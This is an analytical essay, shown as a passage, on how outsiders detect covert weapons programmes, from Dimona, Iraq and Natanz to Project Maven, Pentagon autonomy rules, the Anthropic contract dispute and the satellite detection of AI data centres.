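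Safeguards can detect nuclear work whether or not a cabinet has approved it, so they are useful against officials acting alone. South Korea's government said it learned of its scientists' laser experiments while the country was bringing its Additional Protocol into effect. But safeguards track nuclear material, which calculations, explosives tests and detonators don't require. The early work of France's bomb bureau would therefore have left no traces in inspectors' swipe samples.

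### Programmes found late

The United States discovered Israel's reactor at Dimona in the last months of 1960. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* quotes the historians Avner Cohen and William Burr as saying that Israel had secretly committed itself to a nuclear programme more than five years earlier, had made its deal with France more than three years earlier, and had been digging at the site for at least two years. An American post-mortem in January 1961 found that the agencies had reports that should have alerted them sooner, but nobody had put them together.

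Outsiders who found Israel's reactor at Dimona still could not be sure what it was for. According to Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb*, when American scientists first visited in May 1961, the director told them it was meant to give Israel experience for building nuclear power stations later. Because the reactor was real and the explanation was plausible, Israel could keep giving that explanation for years.

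After Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor near Baghdad in 1981, Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium. International inspectors visited the country's main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year and found the declared material in order, while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings there. Foreign analysts missed the work partly because they were mostly looking for signs of centrifuges. Iraq relied heavily on large electromagnets, a technique that the United States had used in the Manhattan Project and then abandoned as wasteful. Foreign governments suspected that Iraq wanted a bomb but did not know how much it had built until after its defeat in the Gulf War in 1991, when a defector described the work and inspectors with new powers photographed trucks removing the equipment.

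The Soviet biological programme was even larger and stayed hidden longer. After signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, Soviet leaders secretly authorised a huge expansion of their work on germ weapons. From about 1973 they ran much of it through Biopreparat, an organisation that outwardly made drugs and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme.

In April 1979 anthrax killed more than sixty people in Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, while the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, at first found the Soviet explanation plausible. His team later mapped where the victims had been and showed in 1994 that most had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory. The West learned the scale of the Soviet programme only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's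 institutes, defected to Britain. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and a germ factory can look much like a vaccine factory. A small plant would be harder still to spot, as the Pentagon suspected when it set up Project Bacchus.

In 1978 Argentina began a secret uranium enrichment plant near Pilcaniyeu, and only about a dozen people in the country knew of the whole project. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* finds no mention of the plant in American, British or West German assessments before the president announced it in November 1983. The CIA later claimed to have known of it since 1981. But a former Argentine official says that an American diplomat asked to inspect the site because of satellite images, and that his hosts showed him a camouflaged version. Both accounts could be true if the Americans had found the building but not its purpose. The plant was probably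 meant to make submarine fuel, so an analyst who found it and assumed it was for a bomb might also have been wrong.

Natanz, a uranium enrichment plant in central Iran, is the usual example of a success. On 14 August 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile announced in Washington that Iran was building a secret nuclear site there. Independent analysts then identified the site in satellite images, and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency visited it in February 2003. The discovery was useful because it came before Iran had put any uranium into the plant's centrifuges. Some intelligence agencies had probably known about the site sooner, and one of them may have given the group its information.

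The discovery of Natanz looks less like a success if the delay is measured from the start of the centrifuge programme, which Iran later dated to 1985. Inspectors did not notice Iran buying designs and parts from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer. Iran also argued that its safeguards agreement did not yet require it to declare Natanz, because the older rules required a declaration only 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

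| Programme | Start | Discovery | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimona | Secret commitment about 1955; digging by 1958 | Late 1960 | Over five years from the commitment; two or more from the digging |
| Soviet biological weapons | Expansion from about 1973 | Strong suspicion in 1979; scale known in 1989 | About 6 years to suspicion and 16 to good evidence |
| Argentina's enrichment plant | 1978 | Announced in 1983; perhaps known to the CIA in 1981 | Three to five years |
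| Iraq's enrichment effort | About 1982 | 1991 | About nine years |
| Natanz | Centrifuge work in 1985; construction about 2000 | August 2002 | About 17 years from the first work; about two from construction |

In most rows, the lag depends heavily on what counts as the start. Outsiders found buildings within a few years of the first digging, but the work that led to them had usually begun much earlier. A programme that officials start by themselves spends its first years on this earlier work, before any construction.

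No study appears to measure these lags across many programmes. The closest resource is Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset*, which covers 253 plants and records when each was built and operated and whether it may have been built in secret. Its listed variables do not include the date of discovery, but a researcher could add it. The National Academies instead estimated roughly how large an undeclared stockpile or production effort could be without anyone detecting it.

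An average lag would still be too short, because it can't include programmes that nobody has found. Baker gives some reasons to think that few nuclear weapons programmes remain unknown. A state that wants to deter its enemies or gain prestige has to let others know of its bomb, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. These reasons are good for finished weapons but much weaker for a design study that a few officials began and later dropped.

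Future lags may also differ from past ones. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) simulates competition between technologies that help a state hide nuclear work and technologies that help others find it, such as AI analysis of satellite images and trade data. If the concealment technologies improve faster, covert programmes become more likely to succeed. The results depend on assumed rates of progress, so they are more useful for identifying possibilities than for forecasting.

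### How often were the estimates right?

Famous failures make intelligence agencies look worse than they were, because inquiries and journalists examine mistakes and seldom count correct estimates. By Bollfrass's count, American and British estimates of nuclear programmes were right well over 90 per cent of the time, and continental European ones only about half the time. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examined close to 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions between 1957 and 1966, and found that nearly 80 per cent of those it could test were correct. The assessments were highly inaccurate in the late 1950s, when France was preparing its bomb, and highly accurate in the 1960s. The study attributes the improvement to learning from the early failures.

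These percentages are less reassuring than they look, because most countries are not building a nuclear weapon at any given time. An analyst who always answered "no" would usually be right but would miss every programme. A more useful figure would be the share of real programmes that the agencies caught, which these percentages don't show.

Researchers also disagree about whether outsiders more often overestimate or underestimate weapons programmes. Bollfrass found that since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. *Misunderestimation* (2006) describes American errors in both directions, and *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* notes that earlier studies found a tendency to overestimate, although clear overestimates were a minority in its own cases. Some of the disagreement is probably because the studies count different things. An agency can overestimate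 how many countries will eventually want a bomb while underestimating how far a particular country has got.

More information did not always improve estimates. Bollfrass found that estimates were worse for programmes that were large and complex, imported a lot or produced nuclear energy. The last finding seems to conflict with Miller's argument that civilian programmes help to expose weapons work. Both may be right, because a civilian programme attracts attention and inspectors but also provides an innocent explanation for much of what outsiders see.

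Strict inspections improved the estimates, even where inspectors only checked the accounts of open sites. Diplomacy also helped, because analysts could learn something from the restrictions a government refused to accept. Such refusals may be a poor guide if officials have started work before ministers decide. A government might sign a treaty in good faith without knowing what its laboratories were doing, or it might support a treaty while a determined agency head campaigned against it, as Guillaumat reportedly did in France.

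### How much should one sighting count?

Suppose, using invented numbers for illustration, that 5 per cent of the states capable of building a weapon have a hidden programme. Suppose also that an indicator, such as a closed site with unusual power lines, appears in 80 per cent of the states with a hidden programme and 10 per cent of those without one.

Out of 1,000 such states, 50 would have a programme and 950 would not. The indicator would appear in 40 of the 50 and in 95 of the 950. An observer who sees it is therefore looking at one of 135 states, of which 40 have a programme:

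40 ÷ (40 + 95) ≈ 30 per cent

One sighting has raised the probability from 5 to about 30 per cent, so the state is still more likely to be innocent. Now suppose that the observer sees a second indicator with the same error rates, and that it is independent of the first. It would appear in 32 of the 40 guilty states and in 9.5 of the 95 innocent ones, on average:

32 ÷ (32 + 9.5) ≈ 77 per cent

Failing to find an indicator is evidence of innocence, provided that the observer looked properly. The first indicator would be missing in 10 guilty states and 855 innocent ones, so its absence lowers the probability of guilt from 5 to about 1 per cent.

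Early work is harder to judge, because an observer could search carefully and learn very little whatever the result. If the programme is still at the study stage, the indicator might appear in only 20 per cent of real cases. One sighting would then raise the probability that a programme exists from 5 to just under 10 per cent, and a failed search would lower it only to about 4.5 per cent.

The jump to 77 per cent also depends on the two indicators being independent, meaning that an innocent state that shows one is no more likely than other innocent states to show the other. If half of the innocent states with the first indicator also have the second, perhaps because a conventional missile project produces both, the second sighting raises the probability only to about 40 per cent. If both reports come from the same informant, the probability stays at 30 per cent.

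### Iraq in 2003

Before the invasion of March 2003, the American and British governments had many indicators that Iraq was still hiding weapons programmes. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which CIA analysts thought were for centrifuges. An informant had described mobile germ laboratories. Iraq could not account for all its old chemical and biological weapons, and it had obstructed inspectors for years. Anyone who treated these as independent pieces of evidence would have been nearly certain that the programmes existed.

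The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. Here outsiders were late to detect a programme's end rather than its start, taking about thirteen years to establish that the nuclear programme had stopped.

Many of the indicators had shared causes. The reports of mobile laboratories came overwhelmingly from one Iraqi in Germany, code-named Curveball, who later admitted inventing them. They reached Washington in many separate documents, which made the evidence look broader than it was. Iraq's evasiveness also produced several suspicious signs at once. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* attributes this evasiveness to a policy of obscurity meant to deter Iran. A government that wanted its neighbour to fear hidden weapons would behave much like one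 that had them.

Analysts interpreted the remaining evidence in light of what they expected. Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy thought the aluminium tubes were for conventional rockets, and evidence collected after the war supported them. But analysts who already believed Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme saw the tubes as confirmation.

The Butler review, a British inquiry led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reported in July 2004. It found no deliberate distortion of the intelligence, but concluded that the government's public dossier of September 2002 had left out warnings about how thin the evidence was. Checks after the war had cast doubt on a high proportion of Britain's human sources and their reports. According to the review, analysts had also over-reacted to having underestimated Iraq before 1991. They did not want to repeat that mistake,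 which made them more willing to accept worst-case estimates.

International inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that they had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Some officials took this as a sign of skilful concealment. That inference would be reasonable only if inspectors were likely to miss a real programme. By then the inspectors had visited well over a hundred sites and tested the explanation for the tubes, so finding nothing should have lowered the estimate considerably.

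## How do military AI projects begin, and who must approve them?

A military AI project can begin with a memo, a software contract or a trial that nobody regards as weapons work. Unlike a bomb, software that finds targets may need only more data and a larger contract, and people with ordinary authority can approve both. Officials may therefore sign off on every step without anyone having decided to build a weapon.

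### From sorting data to controlling a weapon

Such software tends to gain military functions one at a time. The table gives a likely order and shows where the main American rule, the US defence department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, begins to apply. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) is the source for the directive's terms, as revised in January 2023.

| What the software does | What a person still does | Does Directive 3000.09 apply? |
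|---|---|---|
| Sorts images and reports | Looks for targets | No |
| Marks objects as possible targets | Decides what to attack | No, if the software is not part of a weapon |
| Proposes a weapon for each target | Approves or rejects the proposal | No, on the same condition |
| Guides a weapon to its target | Chooses the target | Yes; some of these weapons need senior approval |
| Chooses targets and attacks them | Activates the weapon, and may be able to stop it | Yes, with senior approval before development and before use |

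The directive does not cover non-weapon systems, so software can move through much of this list before anyone has to approve it as a weapon. A commander who attacks a target that the software suggested must still obey the laws of war.

The last step can be technically small. If the software already sends each approved target straight to a launcher, an engineer can make the system choose its own targets by removing the screen where a person gives approval. Under the directive, this change would call for new tests and a senior review, but the review could happen only if the reviewers were told about the change.

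A weapon counts as autonomous because of what it does after someone activates it, and not all autonomous weapons use AI, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). Much military AI has no connection to autonomous weapons.

### Project Maven

Project Maven has moved through the first three rows of the table in nine years. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, it began in April 2017 under Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defence, to apply machine learning to video from surveillance drones. The software learned from labelled images to recognise objects, so analysts had less video to watch. Work set the project up by memo. An American deputy secretary ranks just below the secretary, who sits in the cabinet, so Maven began below ministerial level, though there is no sign that Work hid it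 from the secretary.

Few people outside defence circles had heard of Maven until 2018, when Google employees learned their company was supplying some of the technology. Thousands of them signed a protest, and Google withdrew that year. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, took over and built a much broader system. It combines more than 150 sources, including satellites, radar and intercepted signals. Its display outlines possible targets in yellow, and friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue. It also proposes a weapon for each target.

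Most of the later decisions concerned scale and money. In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million. Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reported that it would run for five years and bring the software to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the military's top regional and specialist headquarters. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to $1.3 billion. According to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report, another deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, wrote on 9 March 2026 that Maven would become a "program of record" by the end of September. This status gives a project its own line in the Pentagon's multi-year spending plan. By then Maven was the military's main AI system and was already in use in the war with Iran, where American forces were carrying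 out thousands of strikes.

Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. How much their approval adds depends on how long they have to review each one. The head of the intelligence agency that oversaw Maven said in March 2026 that it could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Tom's Hardware also reports that an army corps used about 20 people to match the output of a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 war in Iraq. If 20 people had to check 1,000 recommendations an hour, each would have 72 seconds per recommendation. This calculation combines two separate claims, and public accounts do not give the actual review time.

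Congress knew about Maven. In 2024 Palantir's chief technology officer told the House Armed Services Committee that it had "tens of thousands" of users and asked for more funding. The size of the project is still hard to establish. Tom's Hardware gives more than 20,000 active users in March 2026, four times as many as two years before, which implies only about 5,000 in early 2024. In September 2026 a Pentagon official put the number above 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Perhaps some of these figures count everyone with an account and others only regular users.

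Maven most resembles the French programme between 1955 and 1958, when ministers authorised the work piece by piece. But most of Maven's pieces were public, and at each stage officials could truthfully say that a person still decided whom to attack.

### The Dutch army's information centre

The Dutch army created the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre in March 2020, at the start of the coronavirus pandemic. Its analysts collected material from social media and other open sources to work out how the public was reacting, but the centre never reached the stage of suggesting targets. Some of the material concerned Dutch citizens and protest groups. The Dutch armed forces need a specific mandate to operate at home, usually a request from civilian authorities, and the centre had none for this work.

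The newspaper NRC exposed the centre in November 2020, about eight months after it opened. The defence minister, Ank Bijleveld, suspended its work the same month, and a committee of inquiry under the legal scholar Jan Brouwer later found that it had no legal basis. The army's leaders had set it up as an experiment. It is less clear how much the minister knew before the story.

The centre was part of an army effort to make more use of information in its operations, and it employed data specialists. But public accounts mostly describe people searching the internet and writing reports, so AI probably played only a small part. A similar unit today could use a language model to read far more posts with the same staff.

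The army got into trouble over privacy law and the limits on its role at home, not over weapons rules. If its analysts had studied only foreign soldiers, neither problem would have arisen in the same form, and NRC might have had nothing to report.

### Who reviews an autonomous weapon in the United States?

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. It defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, choose and attack targets without further human intervention. Contrary to some news reports, it does not ban them. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The government says that what is "appropriate" varies with the weapon and the circumstances, and that human judgment does not require manual control.

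On top of the usual tests and legal checks, the weapons it covers need approval twice:

1. Before formal development, from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the country's second most senior officer.
2. Before fielding, from the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

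The deputy secretary can waive this senior review in cases of "urgent military need". A working group of lawyers, testers and AI officials advises the reviewers.

All of these officials rank below the secretary of defence. An American autonomous weapon could therefore pass both reviews, or skip them under a waiver, without a decision by any cabinet member. This is closer to delegation than to what Dahl called alienation, because the secretary knows who holds the power and can take it back, and the Senate has confirmed the people who hold it. But a historian looking for the government's decision to have such a weapon might find only the signatures of officials below cabinet rank.

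The first approval comes before *formal* development, so research, prototypes and trials can take place without it. In the nuclear cases, officials did much of their early work at that stage.

It is unclear how often anyone has used the senior review. In 2019, seven years after the directive appeared, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed it. Breaking Defense suggested two possible explanations: no project had combined enough autonomy with the power to kill, or officials had waived the review. Project managers may also have kept a human approval step in their designs to avoid the review, in which case the directive influenced those designs without a review taking place.

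Congress mostly learns about these weapons after the Pentagon has acted. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it. Each year until the end of 2029, it must also report to them on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. A law for the 2026 budget year also requires notice of any waiver. As the Congressional Research Service describes them, these requirements do not make the department wait before starting work, unlike the 30-day rule for special access programmes. Even complete and accurate reports could omit Maven, because it is not a weapon.

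Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's annual defence bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). If passed, it would go further than a directive, because the Pentagon can rewrite a directive by itself but would need Congress to change a law.

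### New rules and new offices in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it and required a review every year after that. No new version appears to have become public by early December. The memorandum calls for reliable, controllable AI that respects the chain of command. It also directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and officials could easily see a second senior review as one of those barriers.

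A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, warning that a hurried update could weaken testing and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. He also asked whether the Pentagon had told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. Foreign governments may depend on American officials to tell them about such weapons.

Officials approved a new edition of the Pentagon's targeting manual in April without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried a Bloomberg report. The manual describes a human starting each action in current practice. It also describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. The manual is not classified, but the newest edition available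 to the public dates from 2018.

The Pentagon replied that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is compatible with the manual, which was describing the future. But an officer who wants AI that does select or strike targets by itself can now cite official doctrine to request it. The senior review under Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, so the manual did not need it.

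Some other limits on military AI are only advice. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI come from a 2021 memo, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that a memo is not a department instruction. GAO staff surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage and might improve. In February the office that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its ten posts.

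The number of projects is uncertain. Tom's Hardware reports more than 685 AI projects connected with weapons, based on tracking by the Congressional Research Service. The two counts may use different definitions, and a legislator who wanted to know what the Pentagon was building with AI would first have to ask which was right.

Reviewers of some weapons also have less time than before. On 28 September, Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the supply of counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which will leave a record of who refused what. Troops under attack from drones have good reason to want these weapons quickly, but having to explain a rejection makes refusal more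 work than approval.

Hegseth has also been building an organisation for autonomous weapons. In July he created an office by memo to manage the department's unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The command is still a proposal, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, although The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* treated it as already created. In his memo on the command, Hegseth asks for a path to establishing it by October 2027. The president can then establish it under an existing law, but he must notify Congress within 60 days, and the Senate must confirm the commander. The spending powers Hegseth wants may need new legislation.

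The office he created in July is already coordinating investment and shaping the services' priorities. On 1 October the acting army secretary ordered autonomous units across the army and faster delivery of autonomous artillery and missiles by the 2028 budget year. In early December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported further deadlines. As in France in 1955, an organisation is growing before the formal decision that would give it full powers. Here, though, a cabinet member announced it in a public speech, and a Senate committee has drafted its own version of a similar command.

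### International and European rules

Most countries have nothing as detailed as Directive 3000.09, but many have a treaty duty that begins earlier. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges each party to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new "means or method of warfare". A design study should therefore trigger it, so it is one of the few rules that apply at the stage when officials are most likely to have started work before ministers have made a decision.

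In practice Article 36 is weaker than this suggests. Each state reviews its own weapons, usually through military lawyers, and need not publish the results. Only a minority of the parties are known to conduct such reviews regularly. The lawyers assess whether a weapon would be lawful, and they can approve one that no minister knows about. People also disagree about whether software that only suggests targets is a means of warfare. The United States never ratified the protocol, although the Pentagon carries out legal reviews under its own rules.

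The European Union's general law on AI, the AI Act of 2024, does not apply to AI systems that an organisation sells or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same system to hospitals and armies must still comply with the law because of the hospital sales. But if an army uses a civilian system only for targeting, the law does not cover that use. European regulators could therefore know a model well without knowing anything about its military use.

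States have been discussing an agreement on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, government experts had agreed on elements of a possible text, but not on whether it would be binding. The conference gave them two more years to write the text and recommend its legal status, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity, since 163 states in a UN committee had supported a call for negotiations the month before.

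Nearly 100 of the convention's 128 parties wanted a binding treaty soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any one of these countries could block a treaty. Even a strong treaty would probably not cover Maven, because the talks concern weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention.

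### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

AI companies have been setting their own limits. In a January 2026 memo, the Pentagon announced that it would become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force". It also decided that companies must accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States.

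On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) adds that Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it. By 1 October an American appeals court had upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline beside C4ISRNet's article *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

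Reuters reported that Maven was using Claude at the time. Suggesting targets for people to approve was not one of the two uses that Anthropic refused. Anthropic's limit on weapons therefore roughly matched the threshold at which Directive 3000.09 requires the fullest review.

The government has a serious argument that voters choose it, not a software supplier, to decide how the armed forces act within the law, and that soldiers need to know nobody can switch off a tool in the middle of an operation. NSPM-11 requires agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable a system they rely on, or change it significantly without the government's knowledge and approval. It also orders them to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026)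 takes this to include companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's wording is less direct, and a company could argue that a contract term is not a means of disabling a system.

Whether or not Anthropic was right to refuse, its refusal forced the president and the defence secretary to take a public position on whether a supplier could rule out autonomous weapons. Contract officials would normally have settled the terms of use with the company. If every company accepts "any lawful use" in advance, officials will be able to take the next step without asking anyone outside the department.

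### Do commercial models spread military uses unnoticed?

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that military uses of AI are spreading through commercial foundation models, another name for general AI models. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies train these models on huge amounts of data, including personal information from the internet and from data brokers.
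2. Information that helps an advertiser identify and follow people can help an army do the same, so a commercial model may contain some ability to find targets that nobody set out to build.
3. Companies and armed forces can then adapt the model with military data.
4. Governments are looking elsewhere. They worry about models that could help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and they try to identify dangerous models by the compute used in training.

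An American executive order of 2023, which Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. Khlaaf and colleagues object that almost no model of the time had reached the general threshold, and that developers can match a large model's abilities with much less compute. The first objection is out of date, because the largest training runs have since passed 10^26 FLOP. The second still applies, because labelling drone images does not need an enormous model, so a compute threshold would have missed Maven in 2017.

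Their evidence that this was already happening is weaker than their argument. They cite Gospel and Lavender, Israeli systems used in the war in Gaza, but acknowledge that neither is a foundation model. Several of their other examples are proposals or companies' advertising. The use of Claude inside Maven, which became public after they wrote, is better evidence.

People often argue that buying software leaves records. These include contracts with dates and prices, and company policies that someone has to accept or dispute. Reporters could follow Maven's growth largely through its contracts, and the public learned where Anthropic drew its limits because of a contract dispute. Some Pentagon rules require further records. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since September 2026, that requires teams writing software with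 AI to record the models, versions and main datasets they used. Approved AI services must also let designated officials audit and monitor their use. Agencies that want an exception to keep working with a company that NSPM-11 would exclude must report it in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

These records are good evidence of which model an office used, but they show little about why. A licence for a general assistant covers both summarising documents and drafting strike plans, and a contract can be accurate without mentioning either. Most of the newer records also stay inside the government, so superiors and inspectors can read them but reporters cannot. Company logs might be more informative.

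The reply is weakest for open models, which anyone can download and run. NSPM-11 encourages agencies to adapt both open and commercial models. An officer who puts a downloaded model on a computer the army already owns may never sign a contract, and the model's developer has no way of knowing what the officer is using it for.

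## Could a state hide the data centre for a military AI programme?

An army that adapts a downloaded AI model may need no computers beyond those it already owns. Training a large model from scratch takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, in a building with a large power supply and a lot of cooling equipment. A state would find it very hard to hide a site with 100,000 of these chips, but a site with 1,000 would look much like any commercial building from outside. It is uncertain whether a state could hide a site with around 10,000.

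Researchers compare sites in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022, and its newer chips are faster, so a recent site may contain fewer chips than its H100-equivalent figure.

### What outsiders can observe

A large data centre needs chips, electricity, cooling, construction and staff, and each leaves evidence in a different place. The typical capital cost is about $30 billion per gigawatt of the site's total power, mostly for servers and networks, according to *Methodology* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. But construction can be quick. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

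Training a model also takes many people. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These counts probably exclude the people who built and maintained the data centres.

| Method | What it can detect | What else could look the same | Whose consent or help it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
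| Satellite images | Cooling units, rows of backup generators, a substation, the progress of construction | Warehouses and factories; for small sites, hospitals and hotels | Nobody's |
| Infrared images | Heat from a working site | Other industry that gives off heat | Nobody's from space; aircraft need access to the airspace |
| Electricity data | A large load that hardly changes between day and night | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills | The electricity company's, unless spies obtain the data |
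| Chip sales and customs records | How many chips a company or country has bought | Commercial computing; stock for resale | The sellers' and the exporting countries', but not the buyer's |
| Financial intelligence | Large payments to chip makers and builders | Ordinary investment | The banks' |
| Supplier information | Orders for chillers, generators and transformers | Commercial data centres; other large buildings | The suppliers' |
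| Inspections | The number and type of chips in a building | Permitted work, unless inspectors also check what the chips are doing | The state's |

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives an early list of such methods, with precedents. For example, the US State Department checks what foreign buyers do with American arms, and could make similar checks on buyers of AI chips. In the early 2010s, one bank's report of a suspicious transaction led investigators to an international bribery scheme and over $100 million in criminal proceeds. Unlike bribery, however, buying AI chips is not in itself a crime, and thousands of companies have good reasons to do it, so a bank clerk who saw a ministry's payment for them would have little cause for suspicion.

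### How well do satellite images work?

Epoch AI identifies an AI data centre by a combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a nearby substation. The cooling equipment is the most informative, because its type, number and size indicate how much heat the computers give off, and so how much power they use. Seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha suggested a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

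Where Epoch AI could compare its estimates with another figure, they were between 77 and 118 per cent of it. It expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But it had adjusted its model to fit some of the same reference data, so its estimates may be less accurate for new sites. It can also mistake one kind of equipment for another. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it first took air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for the building.

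Satellite images can also be used to check what companies announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined a site in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, and another in Memphis, Tennessee, and found that the visible construction did not always match the announcements. According to the paper, a large building surrounded only by trucks and loading areas is probably a warehouse rather than a data hall. The signs to look for vary by country, since substations are usually outdoors in the United States but may be indoors in hot, dry countries.

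Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers on AI computing, argued in 2024 that satellite images are of limited use because they reveal little about the number and type of chips in a building or how much power the chips draw. The Federation accepts that they cannot show chips indoors, but thinks they can verify construction and give a rough estimate of capacity. Epoch AI's results support the Federation's view on capacity, at least for large sites with visible cooling. Neither method can show whether the computers are used for military or civilian work.

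There is much less evidence on small sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines the size at which each detection method stops working. It relies heavily on a program by Joshua Clymer that picks out data centres in satellite images. In a test, the program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Four is a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their size limit rests on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

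Cooling is a good physical reason to expect a limit near 10 megawatts, though. A site of that size fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but usually needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building is unusual. A 1-megawatt site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. At 0.1 megawatts, the computers fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

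Searching a whole country is also harder than recognising a data centre in a test, because even a low false-alarm rate across millions of buildings would produce more suspected sites than anyone could visit.

### Electricity records

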